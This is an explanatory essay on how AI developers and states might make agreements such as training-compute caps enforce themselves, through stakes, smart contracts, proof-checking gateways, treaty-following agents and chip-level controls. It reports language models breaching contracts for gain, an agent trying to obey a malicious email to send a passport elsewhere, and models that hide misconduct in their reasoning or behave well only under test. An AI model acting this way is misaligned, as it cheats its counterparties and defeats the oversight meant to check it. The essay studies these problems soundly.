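# Self-enforcing agreements that hand enforcement and adjudication to AI systems

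## What it means for an agreement to enforce itself

A self-enforcing agreement holds without a government or a court to compel the parties. Economists use the term for a promise that each side keeps because doing so is in its own interest. Since the arrival of blockchains and capable AI systems, the term has also been used for agreements that software enforces by watching for a breach, deciding whether one has occurred and imposing the penalty. Both senses are relevant to competition between AI developers, who may all gain from restraint but have little means of holding one another to it.

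Consider two developers, A and B, that agree to cap their training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Neither will use more than a set amount of computing power on any one run. The cap gives both of them time to test and secure what they have already built, and it spares both the cost of a race. Suppose that a single number can express what each developer gets from each outcome:

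| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 2, B gets 32 |
| **A breaks the cap** | A gets 32, B gets 2 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 20 by keeping it and 32 by breaking it, a gain of 12. If B breaks the cap, A gets 2 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it, a gain of 6. A does better by breaking the cap whatever it expects of B, and B can reason the same way about A. Both break it and get 8 each, although each could have had 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. A loses nothing by promising to keep the cap and then breaking it, so B has no reason to rely on the promise.

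People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to slow down first even if everybody thinks a slowdown would be safer.

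Developers sometimes hold back alone, which one would not expect from the table. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to comparable standards. This complaint suggests a milder game than the one in the table. Suppose a lone breaker got 18 instead of 32, because a hastily built model might seriously damage its own maker. A would then keep the cap as long as it knew that B was keeping it, so reliable information would be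 enough to sustain the agreement. It is hard to tell from public statements which game developers are playing, and the answer may change as the commercial rewards grow. The payoffs of 20, 32, 2 and 8 represent the harder case, in which A breaks the cap even when it is sure that B will not.

The same trap appears on a larger scale in the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. On this view, economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. That need shrinks as AI systems do more of this better and more cheaply. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions falls behind one that does not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. Each actor might prefer that everyone hold back, but any that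 did so alone would lose out. One hopeful reply relies on intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. Such systems would warn people where the competition was leading and help them agree to limit it, though whether this would solve the problem is disputed. The limits would still need enforcing, and if AI systems did that too, institutions would need people for one less task.

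### Three ways a promise can hold

A promise can hold because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each keeps the cap until the other breaks it, after which both break it for good. By breaking it now, A gains 12 this year and loses 12 in every later year, when it gets 8 instead of 20. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that A gives to a benefit one year away compared with the same benefit today. It reflects both A's impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. A keeps the cap if

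12 ≤ 12δ + 12δ² + 12δ³ + … = 12δ / (1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least one half. This is the economist's self-enforcing agreement. B punishes A merely by ceasing to cooperate, and the prospect is enough to make honesty A's best policy. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, notes that agreements between nations have to be of this kind, because there is no world government to enforce any other.

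The calculation also shows how repeated dealing can fail. If B needs an extra year to notice the breach, A collects its additional 12 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes 12 + 12δ ≤ 12δ² / (1 − δ), and the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. More patient developers could still sustain the agreement, but patience would not help if a training run put A permanently ahead, since B's retaliation would then do A little or no harm. Landymore reports that Amodei fears models may be close to building more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. That could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

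A threat to retaliate does not always deter. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This looks like the strategy in the calculation, where each side stops cooperating once the other does. It discourages a rival only if the rival expects to suffer from OpenAI's lower standards. Otherwise, it mainly protects OpenAI from being the developer that gets 2, and leads sooner to the outcome in which both get 8.

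A promise can also hold because a third party will punish whoever breaks it. If two firms in the same country sign a contract, a court can order the firm in breach to pay. If A had to pay more than the 12 it stands to gain, it would lose by breaking the cap even once. This works even if the parties never meet again and B never retaliates, but it requires a third party that both accept as impartial and that has power over both. Countries usually have no such third party. For Lehmann, a binding agreement is one whose violation brings penalties high enough to deter it, and treaties fall short because nobody can impose such penalties on a state without overriding its sovereignty. A contract between A and B could easily run into the same difficulty if they were based in rival countries.

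Automatic execution, finally, lets the consequence follow from the breach with no person deciding in the individual case.

### The vending machine and the smart contract

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who developed the idea of the smart contract in the 1990s, considered the vending machine its primitive ancestor. A customer puts in coins for a drink at a posted price, a mechanism checks them, and the machine releases the drink and any change. The owner and customer never meet or have to trust each other, and no shopkeeper or judge takes part. The lockbox that protects the coins and stock only has to be strong enough that breaking it open would cost a thief more than the contents are worth.

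Szabo proposed building contracts in the same way into any valuable property that people control digitally. In one of his examples, a car bought on credit, software returns control of the keys to the bank if the buyer stops paying, and permanently removes the bank's access when the buyer makes the last payment. Szabo added that the lock should not engage while the car is moving at 75 miles an hour. The software will make even an obvious exception like this only if somebody thought of it beforehand and wrote it down.

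Smart contracts today are usually programs on a blockchain, a record of accounts and transactions that a network of computers maintains. The program holds assets and releases them when the conditions in its code are met. For the training cap, A and B would each pay a sum into the program in advance. If A broke the cap, the program would transfer A's money to B, and A could not prevent this by refusing to pay, because it would already have paid.

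The comparison with a vending machine is limited because the machine contains everything that matters to the sale of a drink, including the stock, the coins and the device that tests them. Lehmann examines a non-aggression treaty written as a smart contract and finds that the program contains little of what matters. It can pay out only what the parties have deposited, and it can respond only to information on the blockchain. If one nation reports an attack and the other denies it, the program cannot settle the question, so the parties must appoint someone they both trust to report the answer. Replying to Reinsberg, who had argued in 2020 that automatic execution could make international agreements binding, Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is essentially an escrow account, in which a neutral holder keeps money until the parties have met their obligations, and that truly automatic enforcement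 is unlikely.

This argument is a convincing answer to the claim that code alone can bind states, but it is less decisive where an AI system monitors and judges compliance. Lehmann grants that internet-connected devices reporting a breach is technically feasible. He objects that nobody is likely to make such devices trustworthy enough for so important a task, and that whoever runs them would become the trusted third party after all. More capable machines may weaken the objection about reliability, but not the one about who runs them.

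"Self-enforcing" therefore has two easily confused meanings. In the economist's sense, A keeps the cap because of what A wants and expects. In the other sense, more clearly called "automatic enforcement", a machine carries out the terms whatever A wants at the time. Automatic enforcement can also give A a reason to comply, because a machine that is certain to take A's money if A breaks the cap makes keeping the cap A's most profitable choice. But A must first have a reason to hand over the money and to leave the machine alone afterwards, and the machine cannot provide that reason by itself.

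### The five functions of an enforced agreement

Any enforced agreement involves five functions, whether a court, a rival or a program does the enforcing.

| Function | In a vending machine | In the cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the terms | The owner sets the price | A and B define a training run and choose the limit |
| Finding the facts | A sensor tests the coins | Someone measures the computing power that each developer used |
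| Judging the facts | The mechanism compares the sum with the price | Someone decides whether a run counts under the cap and exceeds it |
| Carrying out the consequence | The drink drops | The money in breach passes to the other side |
| Revising the terms | The owner changes the price | A and B adjust the limit as chips and methods improve |

Machines can most easily take over carrying out the consequence, because transferring money requires no discretion once somebody has established the breach. They can also do much of the fact-finding. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computing in GPU-hours, along with details such as the type of work and the model involved. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Auditors could then check how much computing went into making models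 more capable. In the proposal's illustration, this share is 66 percent without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it is 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that companies would be under strong pressure to game it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even that error could let a small breach pass or make an honest developer close to the limit look guilty.

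Establishing facts from a log of this kind soon requires judgment. Software can record that a job used 96,000 GPU-hours, but whether the job was capabilities research or safety research depends on where the parties draw the line and what the engineers were trying to do. A coin mechanism can check a term as simple as a price. For a term that separates two kinds of research, the adjudicator, who decides whether the facts amount to a breach, has until recently had to be a person. AI systems that can read a contract and weigh evidence are now plausible adjudicators, and this is the main thing AI adds to the older idea of a smart contract.

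An AI system could draft the cap, point out loopholes and suggest a new limit each year, leaving the developers free to accept or refuse. It could also have the power to change the limit on its own. This is technically possible, but A and B would then be bound by terms that neither had agreed to. They would have handed over residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, along with routine enforcement.

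### An accord without a penalty

The enforcement problem already exists. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord is voluntary and, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on training, so it is less demanding than the cap between A and B.

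The accord has four of the five functions in some form: written terms, auditors who would find facts, a committee of each company's own board that would judge them, and a promise by the signers to meet regularly to develop standards. It lacks the fifth, a consequence for violations. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States observes that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, wording too loose for anyone to prove a violation. He adds that nothing in the document changes the companies' commercial incentives. The wording has since become somewhat firmer. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced in December that the companies had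 agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and would aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. These deadlines make a failure easier to see but add no consequence for it.

Some legal enforcement remains possible. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that a signer that departs from its commitments could face claims of unfair or deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if a listed company's departure amounts to a material misrepresentation. A court might thus punish a broken promise indirectly, for misleading the public or investors. It is less clear what a court could do about a company that openly announced its withdrawal before changing course. The accord does not require signers to deposit anything that they would forfeit by withdrawing in this way.

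## How a stake held in advance makes a promise credible

A deposit gives each signer something to lose by breaking its word. Suppose developers A and B each hand over a stake, S, before the cap on training runs takes effect. A program holds the money for a year and then returns each developer's stake unless the adjudicator has found that developer in breach. The adjudicator will miss some breaches and may find an innocent developer guilty, so the stake has to be large enough to deter a breach despite these errors.

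### How large the stake must be

Let g be the amount that A gains by breaking the cap, p the probability that it then loses its stake, and q the probability that it loses its stake even though it kept the cap. Breaking the cap is worth g − pS to A on average, compared with −qS for keeping it. A therefore keeps the cap if −qS ≥ g − pS, which rearranges to

(p − q)S ≥ g.

The deterrent comes from the difference between p and q. If the two were equal, A would be as likely to lose its money by keeping the cap as by breaking it, so even a very large stake would not affect its choice.

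In the running example, A gains at most 12 by breaking the cap. If the system punishes 80 percent of breaches and 10 percent of honest developers, 0.7S must be at least 12, so S must be at least about 17.1. A stake of 20 leaves some margin. The table gives the average payoffs with a stake of 20, assuming that forfeited money goes to neither developer:

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
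| **A keeps the cap** | A gets 18, B gets 18 | A gets 0, B gets 16 |
| **A breaks the cap** | A gets 16, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets −8 |

A now does better by keeping to the cap, whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Neither has to be patient or expect to deal with the other again.

Honest developers each lose an average of 2 a year through false findings. Both would still sign, because each gets 18 with the agreement and only 8 without it. They might not sign if the adjudicator were less accurate. If q rose to 0.4 while p stayed at 0.8, the smallest sufficient stake would be 30, and an honest developer would lose an average of 12, which is the full value of the cap to it.

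Deterrence depends on A's own estimate of p. If A believed it could hide an oversized run half the time, the stake would have to be 30 even if the auditors in fact caught such runs much more often. Publishing evidence of how well the auditors perform could therefore deter A as effectively as a larger stake.

### What a stake costs

Even a stake that comes back in full costs its owner what the money could have earned elsewhere. If each developer could earn 5 percent a year on other investments, a stake of 20 would cost it 1 a year. The size of the stake needed depends partly on the currency. Lehmann points out that nations would have to deposit more in a smart contract than in an ordinary escrow account, since cryptocurrencies fluctuate more than conventional money. In the example, a 15 percent fall in the currency would bring the stake of 20 below the required 17.1.

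Some parties will be unable to afford a sufficient stake. If B could raise only 10, the stake would deter it only from breaches that gained it up to 7, and A would have no reason to trust it when the gain was 12. A lender could put up the rest, but B would then be risking the lender's money. The lender would need some way to collect from B after a breach, which is the original enforcement problem. A high stake can also favor large companies over small ones that are just as willing to keep to the cap.

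The gain from a breach may also vary far more than the stake can. A stake of 20 deters any gain up to 14. Perhaps most oversized training runs would bring A less than that, but one in a hundred would bring a decisive lead worth 200. If A could identify that run in advance, deterring A would take a stake of about 286. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that monitoring and penalizing breaches falls short when payoffs are fat-tailed, meaning that rare outcomes can be extremely large. They mention incidents in which somebody exploited such an imbalance, causing a loss of $20 million. When the possible gain is this large, blocking the breach may be more practical than deterring it with a stake.

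### Who receives a forfeited stake

The condition (p − q)S ≥ g does not depend on who receives the forfeited stake, as long as A does not get it back. The simplest arrangement is to pay it to B. If A really has broken the cap, B has lost 18, and A's stake of 20 roughly covers that loss. Paying forfeited stakes to the other developer also cancels out the average cost of false findings, because each developer is as likely to receive a stake by mistake as to lose one.

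But if A has kept the cap, B has lost nothing, and a finding against A brings it a profit of 20. To raise the probability of a false finding from 0.1 to 0.4, B would be willing to spend up to 6 on planting evidence, flooding the adjudicator with accusations or bribing someone. Sun and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a mediator who reports on the parties' private information takes a bribe to misreport it. The mediator runs little risk because no single party can prove the cheating. If A suspected B of such tactics, the stake would also stop deterring A. A would expect to lose 16 by breaking the cap and 8 by keeping it, and the difference of 8 is less than the 12 it could gain by breaking it.

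Sending the money outside the group removes B's profit. It also lets the contract punish both developers when the evidence shows that someone broke the agreement but not who. Suppose that A and B rent chips from the same supplier, and auditors can measure only their combined use. To deter both, the contract must take at least 12 from each whenever the total is too high. Giving the combined 24 to either developer would undo that developer's punishment, so the money has to leave the group.

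The economist Bengt Holmström established the general point in 1982, in his work on moral hazard in teams, where people hold back effort because others cannot see it and will share the benefit. In the notation of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), extra effort is worthwhile for the team if it adds more to output, Y, than it costs the member who makes it, c. But the member receives only a share, α, of that output, and so makes the effort only if α times the addition exceeds c. If two members share output equally, effort that costs 6 and produces 10 is worthwhile for the team, but the member who would make it gets only 5 and so holds back. The shares cannot add up to more than one, so a team that divides exactly what it produces cannot give every member the full benefit of their own effort. Holmström's remedy was to penalize the whole team when output falls short,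 with an outsider collecting the money.

An outsider who collects penalties also benefits from guilty findings. The recipient should therefore have no influence over the evidence or the adjudicator, and the adjudicator's pay should not come from forfeited stakes. The developers could avoid the problem by having the program destroy the money, but they would then lose an average of 4 a year between them even if both kept the cap.

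### Stakes between states

States have the greatest need for such arrangements because they have no court above them. In *Fully-automated liberalism?*, Reinsberg (2020) proposed blockchains as a solution. In a working-paper version, *Blockchain Technology and International Relations*, he observes that blockchains replace a central enforcer with distributed consensus, an agreed record that many computers keep jointly. According to Lehmann, Reinsberg thought this could promote cooperation between states "under relatively benign assumptions".

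Lehmann replies that such a treaty amounts to an escrow account that depends on a trusted arbitrator. The arbitrator would sign its reports with a private key, a secret number that works like a password nobody can reset. If the arbitrator lost the key, it could not report any violation, and a thief who obtained the key could send the money to either side. Reinsberg had conceded that a blockchain is no more effective than conventional international law where transactions need enforcement in the real world. The two disagree largely about how much of a treaty falls under that exception. Lehmann is more convincing here, because the acts that a non-aggression treaty forbids all take place off the blockchain.

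States have occasionally deposited large sums without using blockchains. According to Lehmann, Iran put the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 money into escrow in 1981 as part of the Algiers Accords, which ended the hostage crisis with the United States. In 2003, Libya deposited the equivalent of $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank to lift sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. These cases show that governments will hand over billions to a custodian they accept. However, both deposits helped to settle an existing dispute. To secure a promise not to attack, a stake would have to exceed what the attacker hoped to gain by war, and several billion dollars may be far too little. That sum might be enough to secure a narrower promise that is less tempting to break, such as an obligation to admit inspectors.

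Lehmann also considers whether a state could obtain that much cryptocurrency. Miners, whose computers maintain the Bitcoin network in return for new coins, received about $30 million worth a day in 2024. A country that supplied a tenth of the network's computing power would need about three and a half years to earn $4 billion. Buying the coins would be faster, and the carmaker Tesla once bought $1.5 billion worth in a single quarter, but the country would have to trust that it could sell them later. Lehmann sees the main advantage of cryptocurrency as its being outside every country's jurisdiction, whereas the government of a bank's home country might interfere with an ordinary escrow account. He leaves open why states have not used escrow more often. One possible reason, based on the deterrence condition, is that when the temptation is large and the facts are disputed, the necessary stake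 may be more than any government would freeze.

### Agents that can sign binding contracts

Researchers have tested binding contracts on software agents in social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Early work used agents that learn by trial and error to maximize their reward. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) let one agent propose a contract that transferred reward between agents depending on their actions. The contract took effect only if all the others accepted it. In the paper's simplest example, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains 1 by defecting, but the contract transfers 1.5 from a defector to the other agent, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

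They also proved more generally that if the agents can see everything that happens and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, any outcome in which every agent acts in its own interest at every stage also maximizes the group's total reward. This does not contradict Holmström, because the agents can see who misbehaved and send the money to the others. They tested groups of two, four and eight agents on tasks including Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but only those who eat the apples earn reward. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents performed nearly as well as, or better than, a single controller that directed them all.

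The proof also allows an unfair outcome in which the proposer keeps the entire gain from cooperation. In the training-cap example, A could offer B the cap on condition that B pays A 12 for signing. B would end up with 8, the same as without an agreement, and A with 32. Sun and colleagues expect agents in real systems to compete to be the proposer, for example by blocking rivals' messages so that only their own offer arrives.

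More recent experiments use language models, which can write and discuss the terms themselves. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), six model configurations played four social dilemmas under different arrangements. To form a contract, each player proposed a set of payments, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if everyone accepted it. In the table, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the less successful ones.

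| Arrangement | Mixed group of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners who can see a player's record | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best in the mixed group, which included some weak models. After selection, simple repetition did almost as well without binding anyone. But these games suited repetition because players saw each defection immediately and had an 80 percent chance of another round. Rival AI developers could not count on either condition. The gains from contracts were also uneven. On the same scale, one configuration of Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 percent, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o averaged 45 percent.

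In a board game designed for *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two players cross a grid of colored squares and give up a chip of the matching color for each step. Neither starts with the other's color, so a player may promise to supply chips for some of its partner's steps. Without contracts, players broke an average of 32 percent of these promises. With contracts written in code, a program transferred the promised chip automatically, and a player who could not supply it was immediately given a score of zero for the game. The joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum with these contracts.

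On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79 percent of games with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts were also binding, because a second model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the promise covered that move. But players proposed fewer than half as many additional trades under these as under coded contracts, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed. Wyse and colleagues tested mostly older and smaller models, each playing against a copy of itself, so the gap might be narrower with current systems.

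*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on contracts that nothing enforced, in which a customer and a caterer exchanged payments and meals over 11 weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed to maximize their own returns, broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games against a partner that kept to it as long as they did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after receiving all the meals. A deposit in advance would have prevented this. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering meals once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. It had worked out that losing those payments was cheaper than performing, which in effect meant that S was too small.

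The models often breached even contracts that were easy to fulfill. The breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent when the prompt forbade them to defect first or described incentives such as repeated dealings. But a rival developer would have little reason to rely on an instruction that the other side wrote and could delete.

A stake works only on a party that responds to the prospect of losing it, and the evidence that AI models do so differs from model to model. Malenfant let a model either keep a reward for itself or pay to reveal a hazard that threatened its partner, and varied both the price and the model's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when paying was slightly unprofitable and always paid when it was slightly profitable, so a stake that satisfied the deterrence condition by a small margin would probably be enough for such an agent. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid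 in 97.9 percent of the cases in which it stood to lose by paying, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. But in a fuller version of the game with an unscripted partner, it rarely paid once the price reached 0.15, so a rival could not safely accept its goodwill in place of a deposit.

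## Systems that block a breach before it happens

A stake has to grow with the temptation, and in the running example a stake of 20 could not stop developer A from making an oversized training run worth 200. The alternative is prevention, which means that the forbidden act fails when A attempts it. Suppose that each attempt costs A an amount k, for instance in tampering with equipment, and gets past the block with probability b. Leaving any stake aside, A gains nothing on average by trying if

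bg ≤ k.

If the block fails once in a hundred attempts, an attempt at the run worth 200 has an expected value of only 2 for A. But A also has to lose something with each attempt, because if it could keep trying without loss, a hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) favor preventing breaches by AI agents over compensating for them afterwards, because compensation cannot undo every harm and a legal duty does not by itself give an AI agent a reason to care about breaking it. Designers could put the block between the agent and its tools, in the agent's own decision-making, or in the chips that do the computing.

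### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which stands between the agent and its tools. The agent can affect whatever the contract protects only by asking the Airlock to act, for example to book a hotel. With each request, the agent must supply a proof that the action cannot break the contract, written so that a program can check every step. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise it only returns an error message. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking it is easy, so the agent can do the difficult work without anyone having to trust it.

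In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Spending commitments, including fees, must never exceed €2,000. The passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel booked needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model called an "expert". Both sides choose the model and its prompt before signing. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 in escrow. It pays the €300 to the agency once the agency's agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

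In this example, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it cannot prove that the hotel's rating is sufficient, because the expert has not rated it. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books a night for up to €900. Later, a malicious email instructs it to send the passport to a different address, and it tries to comply, but the Airlock rejects the request. An attempt to collect the €300 while the visa is still pending also fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the same claim succeeds, and the family cannot withhold payment. The Airlock only checks proofs and never detects the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

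The statement that the agent must prove has an exact form. Let s be a state, meaning the contract's current record of spending, bookings, disclosures and so on, and let C(s) mean that s satisfies every clause. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, a request i made in state s could lead to state s′, either along the way or at the end. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v, which in this case hides the contents of the passport. It must prove that

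for all s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

The action must therefore be safe in every situation that the agent cannot rule out. The agent must also prove that the model covers the request, because otherwise any action missing from the model would pass automatically. For the budget, the proof is arithmetic. After the €900 booking, €1,100 remains, so the agent can prove that another booking is safe if it will cost at most €1,100. It cannot prove this for a booking that could cost up to €1,200, even if the hotel would probably charge only €1,000.

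Circumstances can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must stay valid through a stated number of rounds of the Airlock's control routine. After those rounds, the request expires. The same routine ends the contract and refunds the family when the deadline approaches.

The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every accepted action and every round of the control routine keeps them satisfied. By induction, the clauses hold at every moment, whatever the agent tries.

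### What the proof takes for granted

This guarantee concerns the contract's records. To extend it to the real world and to every possible agent, Ciliberto and colleagues need seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the travel contract |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Coverage | The models include everything the tools might do, such as adding a fee |
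| Safe control | The Airlock's own routine never breaks a clause |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock performs exactly the action whose proof it checked |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly |
| Adequacy | The clauses secure the protection that the parties want |
| Isolation | The agent cannot pay, book or send anything except through the Airlock |

The main attraction of the design is that none of these concerns the agent's motives. The parties can also verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign. But they still depend on outsiders. The Airlock can keep the family's recorded commitments within €2,000, but it relies on the payment provider to ensure that actual charges don't exceed those commitments. Lehmann objects to smart treaties because the facts that matter lie outside the program, and the same objection applies here. Ciliberto and colleagues respond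 by having the parties record who answers for each assumption and what happens if it fails, which makes the dependence on outsiders easier to manage but does not remove it.

Adequacy may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. The bookings could then pass the check and still leave the family with a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to impress the expert, and the Airlock would accept the resulting 8 even if the hotel didn't deserve it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems to draft clauses and look for outcomes that satisfy the wording but that the parties would not want. They have not tested this, or measured how often agents can find proofs in time and what resources that takes.

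An Airlock blocks a safe action if the agent cannot find the required proof, and no general procedure can prove or disprove every statement that a contract might require. The guarantee also does not ensure that the family gets its trip, since an Airlock that rejected every request would still keep to the budget. The design does not prevent some other harms. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads. The parties could also use an Airlock to enforce a bargain that hurts everyone else.

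Compliance with the cap on training runs would be easy to prove, because the proof for each computing job would only have to add up the run's total and show that it stayed below the limit. Isolation would be much harder, because A owns its data centers and could send the job to chips that the Airlock did not control. The published construction also covers one agent under one contract, but the cap binds two developers.

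### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty.

The proposal addresses a problem of commitment. An intent-aligned agent might break a treaty without an order because it expects its government to benefit. Maas and Olasunkanmi call such agents "henchmen". Other governments would find it hard to tell whether somebody had ordered the breach and might assume somebody had, so even a government that meant to comply would struggle to prove it. Deliberate cheating would also become easier. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or fear prosecution, but a loyal AI agent has less reason to do any of these. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often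 than people did.

If governments could show that their AI agents would refuse to help break an agreement, they might need fewer intrusive inspections, which can expose military secrets. A country behind in AI could also trust a leading country's promise to share future benefits more. Without such assurance, the leader could break its promise once its advantage became overwhelming.

The idea extends law-following AI, a proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to violate a broad set of legal requirements. O'Keefe and others treat these agents as having legal duties of their own. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the treaty only as a text that constrains the agent's behavior, and leave the legal obligations with the state. A treaty is also better suited than domestic law to securing promises between rivals, because a government can often change the domestic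 law its agents follow but normally needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty.

Suppose that two countries adopted the training cap as a treaty, and an official asked an agent to split an oversized run into two smaller runs and merge the results. In one version of the design, the agent would reason through the request before acting:

1. It notices that the plan might violate the cap.
2. It finds the provision that defines a training run and considers the plausible readings.
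3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as rulings by an arbitral body.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty permits.

If the agent put the likelihood at 40 percent and the treaty permitted 10, it would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

Maas and Olasunkanmi seriously doubt whether such reasoning can be trusted, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. They describe experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, but did not follow that method themselves. The models searched the literature generally and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by nonprofits. Training can make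 this worse. Models that learn to please users may favor interpretations that suit their own government, and penalizing models for openly considering misconduct has taught some to hide such thoughts.

Governments might not need faithful explanations if they could test one another's agents until they were satisfied with the verdicts. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider this a reasonable position, but a model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test. Governments would also have to confirm that the agents in use were the ones they had tested. Oversight becomes harder as agents improve, because an agent that argues better than its overseers could justify a breach without anyone finding the flaw. Maas and Olasunkanmi think current agents are too unreliable for the task and base their proposal on more capable ones, but greater capability would help an agent disguise a violation as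 well as understand a treaty.

Even with a perfectly obedient agent, a government might get around the treaty by using uncovered agents in another department or by having people do the forbidden work.

### Rules enforced by the chips

A rule built into the chips would apply whether a person or an AI system gave the order. An early *Memo* (2024) argued for this approach on the grounds that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort would get around them. Simple versions already exist in consumer products. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives two examples. iPhone hardware is meant to stop users from installing apps from outside the App Store, and Nvidia restricted the cryptocurrency mining performance of some graphics chips to keep them available for gaming.

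In an *Interim Report* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed more adaptable controls for AI chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. They developed the idea in three reports in 2025, beginning with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A guarantee processor beside the AI chip monitors the chip's use, and a secure enclosure protects the device from tampering. To enforce the cap, the guarantee processors would add up each run's computation and stop the run at the limit. The same equipment could instead only report the total and leave enforcement to a stake or to retaliation.

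Rival states would have to trust this equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how they could. One danger is a hidden weakness that only the designer knows about. Some people have speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Software and the logical design of a chip can be checked fairly rigorously, but physical protection is harder to verify. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that states might design the protective enclosure together from the start and justify each choice to one another.

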